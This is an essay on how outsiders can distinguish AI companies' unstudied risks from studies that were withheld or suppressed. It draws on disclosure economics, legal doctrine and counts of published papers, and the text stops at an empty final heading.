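# Telling unstudied risks from studied and suppressed risks at AI companies: what outsiders can observe

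## The two patterns and the cases between them

AI companies test their products for risks and publish part of what they find. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their competitors release many of their models with system cards, documents that describe the developer's tests and the risks it knows of. Their researchers also write papers and blog posts. For many risks, though, nothing has been published. An outsider who notices such a gap, such as a journalist or a regulator, could explain it in two ways. The company may never have studied the risk, or it may have studied it and withheld the results.

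The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some developers are highly transparent, but that the public and policymakers generally know little about how companies build, safeguard and evaluate the most advanced models. They know even less about models that a company uses only internally. The report also says that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding information, but that this leaves independent researchers with less to work with.

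An *unstudied risk* is a risk on which the company has gathered no systematic evidence. A *withheld study* is one that the company ran but did not release, for whatever reason. A *suppressed study* is one that the company withheld because the findings were unfavourable to it. Calling a study suppressed is therefore a claim about the company's motive, which is harder to establish than the study's existence.

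From outside, an unstudied risk and a suppressed study look the same, because in both cases nothing is published. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, write that burying internal research is perhaps the least detectable way for an industry to delay evidence. Technology companies generally require their scientists to sign non-disclosure agreements and decide which of their work is published. Even published results can be hard to interpret. For example, Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the platform banned several key accounts at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook work on interventions that failed, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was the company's first attempt or the first that succeeded. They think the latter is more likely, given how long Facebook has had the problem. That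 is a reasonable guess, but it is based on what one would expect of such a company rather than on any record of earlier attempts.

### Why the difference matters

Most people would blame a company more for knowing its product was hurting users than for failing to check, although failing to check can also be a fault. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction between negligence, recklessness and willful blindness. A negligent defendant should have known of a risk but did not. A reckless defendant knows of a substantial and unjustified risk. A willfully blind defendant believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it, and courts have traditionally treated such a person as no less culpable than someone who knew. The defendant, Pentalpha, had copied everything but the cosmetic features of a rival's deep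 fryer, then hired a lawyer to look for patents without mentioning the copying. The lawyer found none that the fryer infringed. The Court held that a jury could easily find willful blindness on those facts. Another court would have to decide whether the same test fits harm from an AI product, but these distinctions help show why a company may be to blame even if it did not know about a risk.

Legal duties often depend on what information a company has. The US Environmental Protection Agency explains that, under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a chemical manufacturer that "obtains information" pointing to a substantial risk of injury must notify the agency. A manufacturer that never ran the test has no result to report. Wagner (2004) argued in *Commons Ignorance* that US environmental law as a whole had this fault, because it mostly excused firms from studying the harm they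 might cause and was likely to regulate them more if they did. She treated firms' reluctance to produce information and their reluctance to share it as separate problems.

AI law is newer and narrower. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about such risk. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the threshold for "catastrophic" as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars in damage. A chatbot that makes its users lonelier would fall well below that threshold, so a company could decline to study the effect, or study it and withhold the results, without triggering these provisions.

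The remedies also differ. If no study exists, an order to disclose will produce nothing, and somebody has to pay for the research. Paying outsiders to repeat a study the company already has wastes money and possibly years, and the repeat may be worse than the original because the company has better data. US chemicals law covers both situations by letting the EPA require manufacturers to test a substance (section 4) and collect their unpublished health and safety studies (section 8(d)).

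A duty to disclose, used alone, gives companies a reason to avoid learning about risks. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises this concern about proposals to make AI companies publish their safety research, since a company might respond by doing less of it. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues for liability rules that address this by requiring corporations to investigate what they have deliberately left unknown, as well as disclose what they know.

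### Cases in between

Many real situations fit neither pattern cleanly. The examples in the table are invented. They all concern one company that sells a companion chatbot and the risk that its heavy users withdraw from other people.

| Case | Does a study exist? | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Unstudied risk | No | Nobody has thought of measuring whether users see less of their friends. |
| Informal awareness | No | Support staff swap stories about users who have stopped going out, and nobody counts them. |
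| Avoided knowledge | No | An analyst proposes matching chat logs to a loneliness survey, and a lawyer tells her to drop it because the answer could surface in court. |
| Stopped study | In part | A six-month trial ends in week five, after the early figures look bad. |
| Partial release | Yes | The company publishes the average effect on all users and leaves out the heaviest ones. |
| Study withheld for a defensible reason | Yes | Only 3% of users answered the survey, and the team thinks the result too weak to publish. |
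| Suppressed study | Yes | The trial finds heavy users lonelier, and an executive blocks the paper because of it. |

Avoided knowledge is a deliberate decision not to collect or analyse data because the answer could be damaging. It is the hardest case to classify as either unstudied or suppressed, because the risk remains unstudied but the decision is morally much closer to suppression. The idea is broader than willful blindness, which requires a belief that the bad fact is highly probable; a company can decline to look merely because the answer might be bad. Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, reviewed 68 works on eight industries and classified separately the practices of preventing risky research, running it covertly so that the company can hide or abandon it, and suppressing publication. The best-known allegation of avoided knowledge at a technology company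 concerns Meta, whose lawyers, according to four staff members, advised researchers against gathering sensitive data about children. *The logic of strategic ignorance* describes ignorance as an asset that helps institutions deny liability after a crisis.

Most gaps in knowledge can be explained without assuming that anyone created them on purpose. Fernández Pinto describes the historian Robert Proctor's three kinds of ignorance: knowledge that nobody has acquired yet, ignorance that results from choices about who does science and what they study, and ignorance that somebody deliberately creates or maintains. Frickel et al. use the related term "undone science" for research that civil society groups think would benefit the public but that is left unfunded, incomplete or ignored. An unstudied risk at an AI company could come about in any of these ways. For example, a team of twelve with forty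 risks on its list will leave some unstudied even if nobody wants to avoid the answers.

Informal awareness is probably common in technology companies. A factory has to decide to collect data on its product's effects, whereas, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, many digital products gather data on their users as they run, and content moderators see daily what kinds of harmful posts appear. It is therefore hard to believe that a company is unaware of a harm that shows up in ordinary use. But without testing, a company might entirely miss a harm that does not show up there, such as a model's ability to help with a rare and dangerous laboratory procedure. A company can also keep awareness informal deliberately. Legg and colleagues list as a separate tactic limiting internal communication, on legal advice, to mask what the company knows.

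A stopped study is one that the company planned or began but did not complete. The company may have cut the budget, or it may have seen early signs of an unwelcome answer. Sometimes the record leaves little doubt about the reason. When research on nicotine addiction in rats was going badly for Philip Morris, the tobacco company ordered the lead scientist to close his laboratory, kill the animals and never try to publish. Usually there is no such order to find. Partial release poses a different difficulty, because every published number may be true and the reader can't see which numbers are missing.

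### Why studies stay unpublished

Medical researchers have studied non-publication most closely. *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?* (Song, Loke and Hooper, 2014) reviews 54 surveys of investigators' reasons for not publishing. About half of all medical and health studies go unpublished, and in the median survey, investigators had never submitted 85% of the unpublished studies to a journal. The most common reason was lack of time or low priority (a median of 33%), followed by incomplete studies (15%), studies not intended for publication (14%), unimportant or negative results (12%), poor quality or design (11%), and trouble with a sponsor or funder (9%).

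The sponsor figure is less reliable than the rest because it comes from only four surveys. In one, from 1990, sponsors' control of the data was the reason given for 24% of 78 unpublished studies; in the three later surveys, the figures were 5%, 7% and 11%. All the figures also depend on respondents' explanations of their own conduct. Some who answered "low priority" may have been disappointed with a result, since Song and colleagues note that researchers short of time have good reason to write up their exciting findings first.

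These proportions do not apply directly to AI companies. Unlike university scientists, company scientists often don't depend on publishing for their careers, so companies probably leave more studies unwritten for innocent reasons. *On closed-door AI safety research* similarly argues that time, effort and the modest novelty of engineering work likely explain most unpublished safety research. It also lists reasons for not publishing that a fair-minded outsider might accept. A write-up could teach people how to get past a model's safeguards or help competitors build more capable systems, and an early finding could raise a false alarm.

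The self-interested motives listed in the same essay include hiding bad news, such as a safety problem the company cannot fix, and keeping good news from rivals, such as a technique for making models safer. Sandhaus and colleagues, whose 2025 interviews the essay cites, found people in the self-driving car industry who regarded safety knowledge as a competitive edge. Withholding a study to protect that edge is open to objection, but it is not suppression, because the study contains nothing unfavourable to the company.

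### Two questions and the weight of a sign

An outsider needs to know whether a study exists and, if it does, why the company did not release it. Evidence on the first question does not answer the second. For example, a former employee's CV that mentions "a longitudinal study of user loneliness" is good evidence that somebody ran one, but it does not show whether the findings were bad, the method failed or the author left before writing it up.

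A sign helps with either question only if it is more likely under one explanation than under another, in which case it is a *signature*. The *likelihood ratio* measures by how much. For the question of existence it is

likelihood ratio = P(sign, if the company ran a study) ÷ P(sign, if it did not)

and multiplying the odds one held beforehand by this ratio gives the odds one should hold after seeing the sign.

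Suppose a type of job advertisement appears at 60% of companies that ran a study and 40% of those that did not, making it 1.5 times as common at companies with a study. Someone who began at even odds should now put the chance of a study at 60%, and someone who began at 20% should put it at about 27%. Both estimates change little. Suppose another sign appears at 40% of companies with a study and 5% of those without, making it 8 times as common at companies with a study. The same two people should then move to about 89% and 67%. The second sign is stronger evidence, even though fewer companies with a study show it, because it rarely appears at companies without one.

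The sign's absence is much weaker evidence than its presence. If 40% of companies with a study show the sign, 60% do not, and 95% of companies without a study also lack it. The likelihood ratio for not finding it is then 60 ÷ 95, or about 0.63, which lowers a 50% probability that a company has a study only to 39%.

Silence has a ratio too. A company with no study is always silent. If companies published half of the studies they ran, roughly the medical rate, a company with a study would be silent half the time. Silence would then have a ratio of 0.5, which would lower even odds that a study exists to a one-in-three chance. If companies published only one study in ten, the ratio would be 0.9 and silence would barely change the odds. Nobody knows the true rate for AI companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose that journals require independent ethical approval for industry studies, perhaps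 along with registration, which would give some idea of how many attempted studies go unpublished.

Several weak signs can combine into stronger evidence, but their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the signs are independent given each explanation. For example, a single budget cut may lead a company to withdraw a job advertisement and close the team that posted it, so multiplying the two ratios would count the cut twice.

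Estimating motive takes a separate calculation, which compares companies that withheld a study because of its findings with companies that withheld one for any other reason. The line in the CV had a high ratio for whether a study exists, but if it appears equally often in both of these groups, its ratio for motive is 1. An outsider who is 89% sure that a study exists, and who thinks that a third of withheld studies are suppressed, should put the chance of suppression at about 30%.

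## What economic theory says about a company's silence

Nobody knows how often AI companies publish the studies they run, but since about 1980 economists have studied what to expect if a firm publishes only when it benefits and its audience knows this. The main question is what the audience should conclude when the firm publishes nothing.

### Why silence might give bad news away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. He may withhold information but may not lie. If he says that a box has at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it has exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the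 box is empty. Buyers will pay only for the fewest apples consistent with what he says, so he does best by giving the exact number.

The argument also holds for an audience that starts out more trusting. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, imagines students whose grade averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. At first only those with 3.8 or more show their grades. The others average 2.9, so anyone looking at a silent student assumes 2.9, and every student between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by showing their grades. Once they do, the remaining students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 have the same reason to show theirs. This continues down to 2.0, because the best members of any silent group are above its average. Economists call the process *unraveling*. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman whose customers expect anything he withholds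 about his product to be unfavourable.

In Grossman's model, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying, because the seller reveals everything anyway. If AI companies were in the seller's position, outsiders would hardly need any evidence beyond what the companies disclosed. They could conclude that a company that published nothing about loneliness among its users had found the worst possible result.

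Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter's *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology* lists three conditions for unraveling, in which sellers disclose what they know because buyers treat silence as bad news. Buyers and seller must interpret the information in the same way, the seller must be able to communicate it credibly and at no cost, and buyers must know that he has it. The third condition holds in Grossman's example, where buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but not for AI companies, because outsiders don't know whether a company has studied the risk.

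### How a company with bad news can pass for one with none

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why managers are reluctant to release forecasts that would move their share price without affecting later earnings. In its model, a manager sometimes has no information and cannot prove that he has none. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) developed the idea. Investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether the manager has no information or is withholding bad news. Firms whose managers have no information are average on the whole, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and get a higher share price than the news warrants.

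A simple version of the model gives exact numbers. Let x be a product's safety, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with every value equally likely. With probability p, the company has run a study and knows x. Otherwise it does not know x. It cannot lie, and publishing is free. Outsiders judge a company that publishes by its x and a silent company by T, the average x of all silent companies. A company with a study does better by publishing if its x is above T and by staying silent if its x is below T.

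The silent companies are therefore a mixture. A share 1 − p of all companies have no study, and their products average ½. A share pT have a study with a result below T, and theirs average T/2. T has to equal the average of the whole mixture:

T = [(1 − p) × ½ + pT × T/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pT]

Multiplying out gives pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

T = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p

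Putting this back into (1 − p) + pT shows that a share √(1 − p) of all companies are silent. The silent companies with a study make up pT, or √(1 − p) − (1 − p). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that a silent company has a study:

P(study, given silence) = 1 − √(1 − p)

| Chance that a company has a study (p) | It withholds results below (T) | Chance that a silent company has a study |
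|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

If p is 50%, 500 of 1,000 companies have no study and are silent. Another 207 have a study but withhold it, so 29% of the 707 silent companies have a study. If p is 90%, outsiders are more suspicious of silence, so the threshold falls to 0.24 and a company with a study is less likely to withhold it. But 216 of the 900 companies with a study still do, and only 100 companies have no study, so 68% of the 316 silent companies have a study. As p approaches 100%, the threshold approaches zero, which is Grossman's result.

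In this model the likelihood ratio of silence is T, the fraction of companies with a study that stay silent. Because T is always below ½, silence alone always makes a study less likely than it seemed before. A silent company is more likely than not to have a study only if p was above 75%. Someone who argues that a silent company must be hiding a study therefore needs other grounds for thinking that it ran one.

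Evidence of research capacity can provide those grounds. Suppose an outsider puts p at 50%, then raises it to 90% after learning that the company employs a team of social psychologists and surveys its users every month. If the company has still published nothing, the chance that it has a study rises from 29% to 68%. The chance is higher, at about 79%, if the company settled on silence before anyone outside knew about the team, because it would have withheld everything below 0.41 on the assumption that outsiders put p at 50%.

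Jung and Kwon also described how a company can later reveal that it withheld a result. Suppose a company has a result of 0.3 and withholds it because people rate silent companies at 0.41. Then a newspaper investigation lowers public opinion of the product to 0.2. The company's result is now better than what people believe, so it publishes, and the date of the study may show that it had the result before the investigation. An outsider would have to check when the company collected the data, because it might instead have begun the study in response to the investigation.

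### Estimates from earnings forecasts

Company managers sometimes publish forecasts of their annual earnings and sometimes don't, and economists have used this to estimate how often managers withhold information. Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020), in *How often do managers withhold information?*, fitted a model of withholding to these forecasts. In their model, managers care about the share price, and a manager who has information one year is more likely to have it the next. They estimated that managers face a disclosure friction 35% of the time, that informed managers withhold their information 17% of the time, and that a silent manager has information 24% of the time.

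The third figure follows from the other two if a manager who faces a friction counts as uninformed. In 1,000 manager-years, frictions keep the manager silent in 350. He could speak in the other 650, but in 17% of those, about 110, he chooses not to. He is therefore silent in about 460 years, and chooses silence in 24% of them.

If p is 65%, the uniform model above predicts that informed managers withhold 37% of the time and that 41% of silent managers are informed. Real managers seem to withhold less often. Smith points out that they often disclose bad news, which a model of managers who care only about the short-term share price cannot explain. They may want a reputation for candour, or fear that shareholders will sue if they keep quiet.

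Even for earnings forecasts, the estimates vary widely. Marinovic's *How Often Do Managers Withhold Information?*, an earlier version of the paper that used quarterly forecasts, put strategic withholding at between 4.3% and 20.7% of the time when there was no friction. *The dynamics of concealment* (Bertomeu, Marinovic and colleagues, 2022) modelled how managers build reputations over time and estimated that firms conceal information about 40% of the time. That is more than twice the corresponding figure from 2020, whether it is a share of all periods or only of those in which the manager knows something.

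There are better reasons not to apply the 24% figure to AI safety research. A company reports its earnings whether or not the manager forecast them, so investors and economists eventually see the actual number. Nobody has to report whether a chatbot made its users lonelier. Earnings are also reported every year, whereas a safety study has no due date and outsiders may not know that anyone planned one. Smith also doubts that the model suits earnings guidance, asking how a firm could lack useful information about its own earnings. He thinks it fits drug trials better, because their results are verifiable and arrive at times that investors can't predict. Safety research at AI companies looks more like drug trials in its timing, but its results are harder to verify.

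### How disclosure duties affect the decision to study

In Dye's model, chance determines which companies have information. In Polinsky and Shavell's model (*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, 2010), each firm decides whether to pay to learn how much harm its product causes, at a cost that differs between firms. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. A mandatory rule makes it publish both, so a study is worth less to the firm and fewer firms run one.

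In the uniform example, if p is 50% and a company's profit equals outsiders' estimate of x, having a study is worth 0.17 to the company on average under voluntary disclosure. Under an enforced duty to disclose, it is worth nothing on average, because the gains from good results and the losses from bad ones cancel out. Half of the 0.17 comes from being able to hide a bad result. The other half arises because, under voluntary disclosure, outsiders suspect a company with no study of hiding something and rate it at 0.41. They would rate it at 0.50 if the law made every informed company disclose, because they could then believe that a silent company knows nothing.

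In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a study still has some value to a firm under mandatory disclosure, since the firm can adjust its price to what it learns. But the firm usually captures only part of the benefit to society (half, if demand is linear), so it studies too little. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives consumers the bad news that firms already have, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to run more studies, some of which bring good news that consumers would not otherwise get.

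An enforced duty to disclose would make it much easier for outsiders to tell whether a silent company has suppressed a study or never studied the risk. It would also lead companies to skip some studies that they would otherwise have run and suppressed. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter similarly find that when managers must pay to learn about a risk, a duty to disclose may not increase disclosure.

All this assumes that the duty can be enforced. Polinsky and Shavell suppose that the state can, at least sometimes, discover whether a firm has information, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. A private auditor has no such powers, so a firm that has run no study can't hire one to certify that. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that all firms begin with the same expectations about their products. If some firms already have their own suspicions about their products, consumers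 will infer that a firm that avoids studying its product expects more harm than average.

A government that could perfectly regulate what firms study would not face this trade-off, because it could require both the tests and their disclosure. In practice, regulators can only require tests they know to ask for. Polinsky and Shavell cite US rules that require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and to test whether a mattress resists fire but not whether its smoke is toxic.

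Liability changes the results above only if it is strict. Under a negligence rule, firms avoid liability by taking due care, so consumers still bear the harm. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm however careful it was. Consumers who know they will be fully compensated don't mind how risky the product is, so a bad finding doesn't reduce the firm's sales, and mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. The firm still has a reason to study the risk, because it can use the result to work out what compensation will cost and set its price accordingly. If users can protect themselves, the firm even gains by publishing bad findings, since users' precautions reduce the harm it has to pay for.

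The result depends on victims collecting damages. A chatbot user who has drifted away from his friends would struggle to prove what caused it or how much he lost. He would want to know about the risk in advance, but the company would still have a reason not to tell him.

The threat of punishment for concealment can even make silence good news. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model a firm that may pay a penalty if bad news it has hidden comes out. One of their examples is GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion after four employees reported that it had concealed two studies of its diabetes drug Avandia. If investors expect firms to disclose bad news for fear of such penalties, they will take silence as a sign that a firm has none. But silence then becomes attractive to firms with bad news, so it never reassures investors completely. In a version of the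 model where exposure depends on a whistle-blower who must bear the cost of investigating, some concealment remains however large the penalty, because without any concealment nobody would have a reason to investigate.

### Whether people are suspicious enough

Unraveling requires an audience that assumes the worst when information is withheld, and people in experiments often don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), subjects played a game in which a sender could reveal a piece of information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average.

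The unraveling can stop even if only part of the audience is credulous. In the uniform model, a company that everyone knows has a study would in theory have to disclose the result. But if half the audience treats a silent company as average, and the company cares about the average opinion of the whole audience, it can withhold the worst third of possible results. The credulous half rates a silent company at 0.5 and the sceptical half rates it at about 0.17, which averages 0.33, so the company does better by withholding any result below that.

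The finding about feedback suggests that audiences will differ in how well they interpret silence. Investors who follow a firm for years see its earnings and can learn what its silences meant. A chatbot user seldom finds out that an unpublished study existed, let alone what it contained, and so has little chance to learn this. A regulator or specialist journalist may be more suspicious than the average user, and perhaps too suspicious. In the uniform model, someone who assumed every silent company was guilty would be wrong 71% of the time at p = 50%.

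### How AI companies differ from the model

In the simple model, publishing is free and a company withholds only results that would hurt it, so every withheld study is a suppressed one. But publishing usually costs something. Smith presents a 1983 model by Verrecchia with a fixed cost of disclosure, which might represent the effort of verifying a result or the value of a trade secret to a rival. If that cost is 0.1 in the uniform example, with p at 50%, companies withhold results below 0.52 instead of 0.41. They would have published about a fifth of those withheld studies if publishing were free.

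The cost also depends on what the company has found. Smith explains that models of competition yield different results depending on whether good news for the firm is good or bad for its rivals. An AI company whose safeguards work better than anyone else's gains by announcing this, but not by explaining the method. A company that finds companion chatbots in general to be harmless would help its competitors by publishing, because their customers would be reassured too, so it might keep quiet even though the result is favorable.

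AI companies also have several audiences. Suppose a company finds that its model can give expert help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. Investors may see this as a sign of the model's ability, while a regulator sees it as a reason to restrict the model. Unraveling begins with the silent company that has the best news, but these audiences disagree about which news is best. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter cite several later papers in which unraveling fails because there is a second audience or because companies can disclose untruthfully. Smith also describes a model by Wagenhofer in which another party can act against the firm and is more likely to do so when the firm's news is better. The firm may then disclose only moderate results.

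Safety findings are also hard to verify. Grossman's argument concerns facts that a third party can easily check, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasts these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist, which a patient cannot check because it isn't clear what "best" means. A company's claim that its chatbot does not make people lonely is somewhere between the two. The company can publish its figures, but their meaning depends on which users took part, how the researchers measured loneliness and how long they followed people, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the chat logs. A company with a good result may leave the study unpublished because it expects nobody to believe the result.

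Smith notes that the silent, "uninformed" group in Dye's model can include managers who have information but cannot convey it credibly, or who don't care about the share price. For an AI company, p is then the chance that it has a study that would convince outsiders and some interest in convincing them. The chance that it has any study at all may be much higher. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 companies have studied a risk, but only 500 meet both conditions. Of those 500, 293 publish and 207 suppress a bad result. The other 400 companies with a study stay silent whatever they found, and the 100 without one are silent too. An outsider should then put the chance that a given silent company has a study at 86% (607 of 707), and the chance that it is suppressing a bad result at 29% (207 of 707).

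## Gaps and imbalances in what companies publish

A company's silence about a risk is weak evidence on its own. Outsiders can learn more by comparing it with what the company has published on other subjects and what other organisations have published on the same risk. Papers are a natural place to begin because anyone can count them.

### Counting papers by topic

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Of these papers, 1,178 concerned safety or reliability.

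Strauss and colleagues took most of their data from OpenAlex, an open database of research, selecting papers with a term such as "language model" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. They added the papers and research posts on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They counted a paper as a safety paper if it contained a word such as "risk", "bias" or "alignment" and one of OpenAI's models then classified its subject as safety or reliability. They divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

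They conclude that companies neglect the risks that appear once people are using a product. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes topics of this kind, compared with 6% of university papers. Both percentages are of all the generative AI papers, not just the 1,178 safety papers, and come from a separate keyword search of titles and abstracts. The table gives the counts after the papers were divided by author.

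| Topic | University papers (share of 3,578) | Company papers (share of 1,527) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Effects on behaviour, including persuasion | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
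| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| All topics, as reported | 217 (6%) | 67 (4%) |

If the companies had published on these topics at the universities' rate, they would have produced about 93 papers instead of 67, a difference of roughly one paper per company per year. Companies published much less than universities on medicine, misinformation and finance, but about twice as much on accuracy, relative to their output. The two groups published at almost the same very low rate on behaviour, the topic where one might most suspect a company of hiding something.

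A research gap that companies share with universities is poor evidence of concealment. University researchers don't sell chatbots, yet they also wrote little about whether chatbots manipulate people. Both groups may prefer problems they can test on a model within days to problems that require following people for months. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, but also an older philosophical concern with existential risk, which spread through the companies' research and eventually reached universities. That concern would leave everyday harms unstudied without anyone hiding a result. Companies also don't avoid safety research in general, since it accounts for 16% of their generative AI papers, compared with 12% of the universities'.

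The comparison doesn't excuse the companies, though, because they have data that universities lack. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies hold internal incident reports and logs of how people use their products, which outsiders mostly can't get. One would therefore expect companies to publish more than universities on what happens to users, and even equal rates would need explaining. Universities are also not fully independent of the industry. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing and found that 28% had at least one industry author, rising to more than a third in 2024.

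The keyword search is also rough. The medical list includes "hospital" and "clinician" but not "patient" or "doctor". Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers it found counted as safety or reliability research. The search for behavioural papers used words such as "sycophancy" (a model's tendency to flatter its user or agree too readily), "addictive" and "persuasion", but not "loneliness" or "dependence". Strauss and colleagues report no papers on addiction or on relationships with chatbots, although OpenAI published research on emotional dependence in March 2025, the last month they covered.

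The study also left out system cards and did not collect papers from Meta's website. It notes that its data seem to lack an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations. If a search can miss such a widely cited paper, a count of zero on a narrow topic calls for a second search before anyone draws a conclusion from it.

A larger, more recent count covers the whole field. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They identified 2,182 safety papers, of which 94% relied on automated metrics, about 1% studied people, and 0.8% drew on deployed systems. Among 4,226 AI ethics papers, 10.5% studied people and 4.8% drew on deployed systems.

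Part of this contrast follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro define safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and they put discrimination, privacy and misinformation under ethics. But the count supports the idea that the gap comes from the field's habits. Safety researchers rarely study people, so a company that has published nothing about its users is typical of the field.

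Someone who read only conference papers would wrongly conclude that companies had ignored biological risk, which they routinely test for. Only one of the 2,182 papers was mainly about biological risk, and 11 were about testing for dangerous capabilities. Yet Silva and Oduro note that the developers' own safety frameworks concentrate on biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers report their tests for these risks mostly in system cards.

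### Signs that are stronger than a gap

An imbalance between favourable and unfavourable findings on one topic is more informative than a gap, because it shows that the company studies the topic. It does not show whether the company practises *selective publication*, releasing favourable findings more often than unfavourable ones. Former staff have alleged that OpenAI does this with its economic research.

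Suppose a company has published six independent studies of how its chatbot affects users' mood, all favourable. If half of such studies come out favourable, a company that publishes everything would have this record one time in 64. A company that publishes only favourable results would always have it, so the record is 64 times as likely under selective publication. But if the chatbot does improve users' mood and nine in ten studies come out favourable, a company that publishes everything would have the same record 53% of the time. The record would then be only 1.9 times as likely under selective publication.

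The outsider therefore needs an independent estimate of how often such studies turn out badly. AI has no equivalent of the registries that list drug trials, so the best source is usually research by people outside the company. Bosten and Kleinberg cite an analysis that made this kind of comparison in nutrition research. Studies funded entirely by industry were seven times more likely than studies with no industry funding to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

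Such an estimate is becoming possible for AI's effect on learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes several randomized experiments with mixed results. In one, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. In another, with 117 people, ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what people learned. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved performance while it was available and worsened it afterwards. A developer that had published half a dozen studies on learning, all favourable, would stand out against these results.

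Meta's published research is the best-documented example of a favourable record in the technology industry. Bak-Coleman and colleagues list papers in which Meta's researchers found that Facebook helps people grieve, improves longevity and well-being, encourages reciprocity, reduces inequality and gets voters to the polls. They accept that every finding may be true. But each paper asks a different question, so Meta could have chosen questions likely to have favourable answers rather than withheld unfavourable results.

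Their comparison of statistical standards is more persuasive. A Meta study of well-being accepted benefits as significant at p < 0.1. In a later collaboration on the 2020 US election, researchers found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. After they corrected for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, and they treated the effect as not significant. Even the corrected figure would have met the threshold used in the well-being study. Such corrections are good practice, so the problem is the looser standard for benefits. Readers can find this kind of imbalance in the papers, without leaked documents.

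Another strong sign is when a company stops publishing results it used to release regularly, because the earlier results show that it could measure the risk. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. If OpenAI published that figure every quarter for two years and then stopped, an outsider could be fairly confident that it still had the data to calculate it. OpenAI might have stopped calculating the figure, disliked the latest value, or replaced the measure with a better one, though in that last case it would have every reason to announce the change.

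A fall in a company's total output is much harder to interpret. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications on generative AI dropped steeply between 2023 and 2024. But output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which suggests that at least part of DeepMind's drop came from a field-wide trend or from the database itself.

A rival's paper can also make a company's silence more suspicious. If one company publishes a study of its own chat logs, a competitor with similar logs can no longer say that nobody knows how to do such a study or that privacy concerns prevent it. The competitor's researchers have probably read the paper and may well have tried the same analysis. Suppose that, before considering the competitor's silence, an outsider raises the estimated chance that it has done such a study from 30% to 70%. In the uniform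 model of disclosure, the chance given its silence then rises from 16% to 45%.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their users

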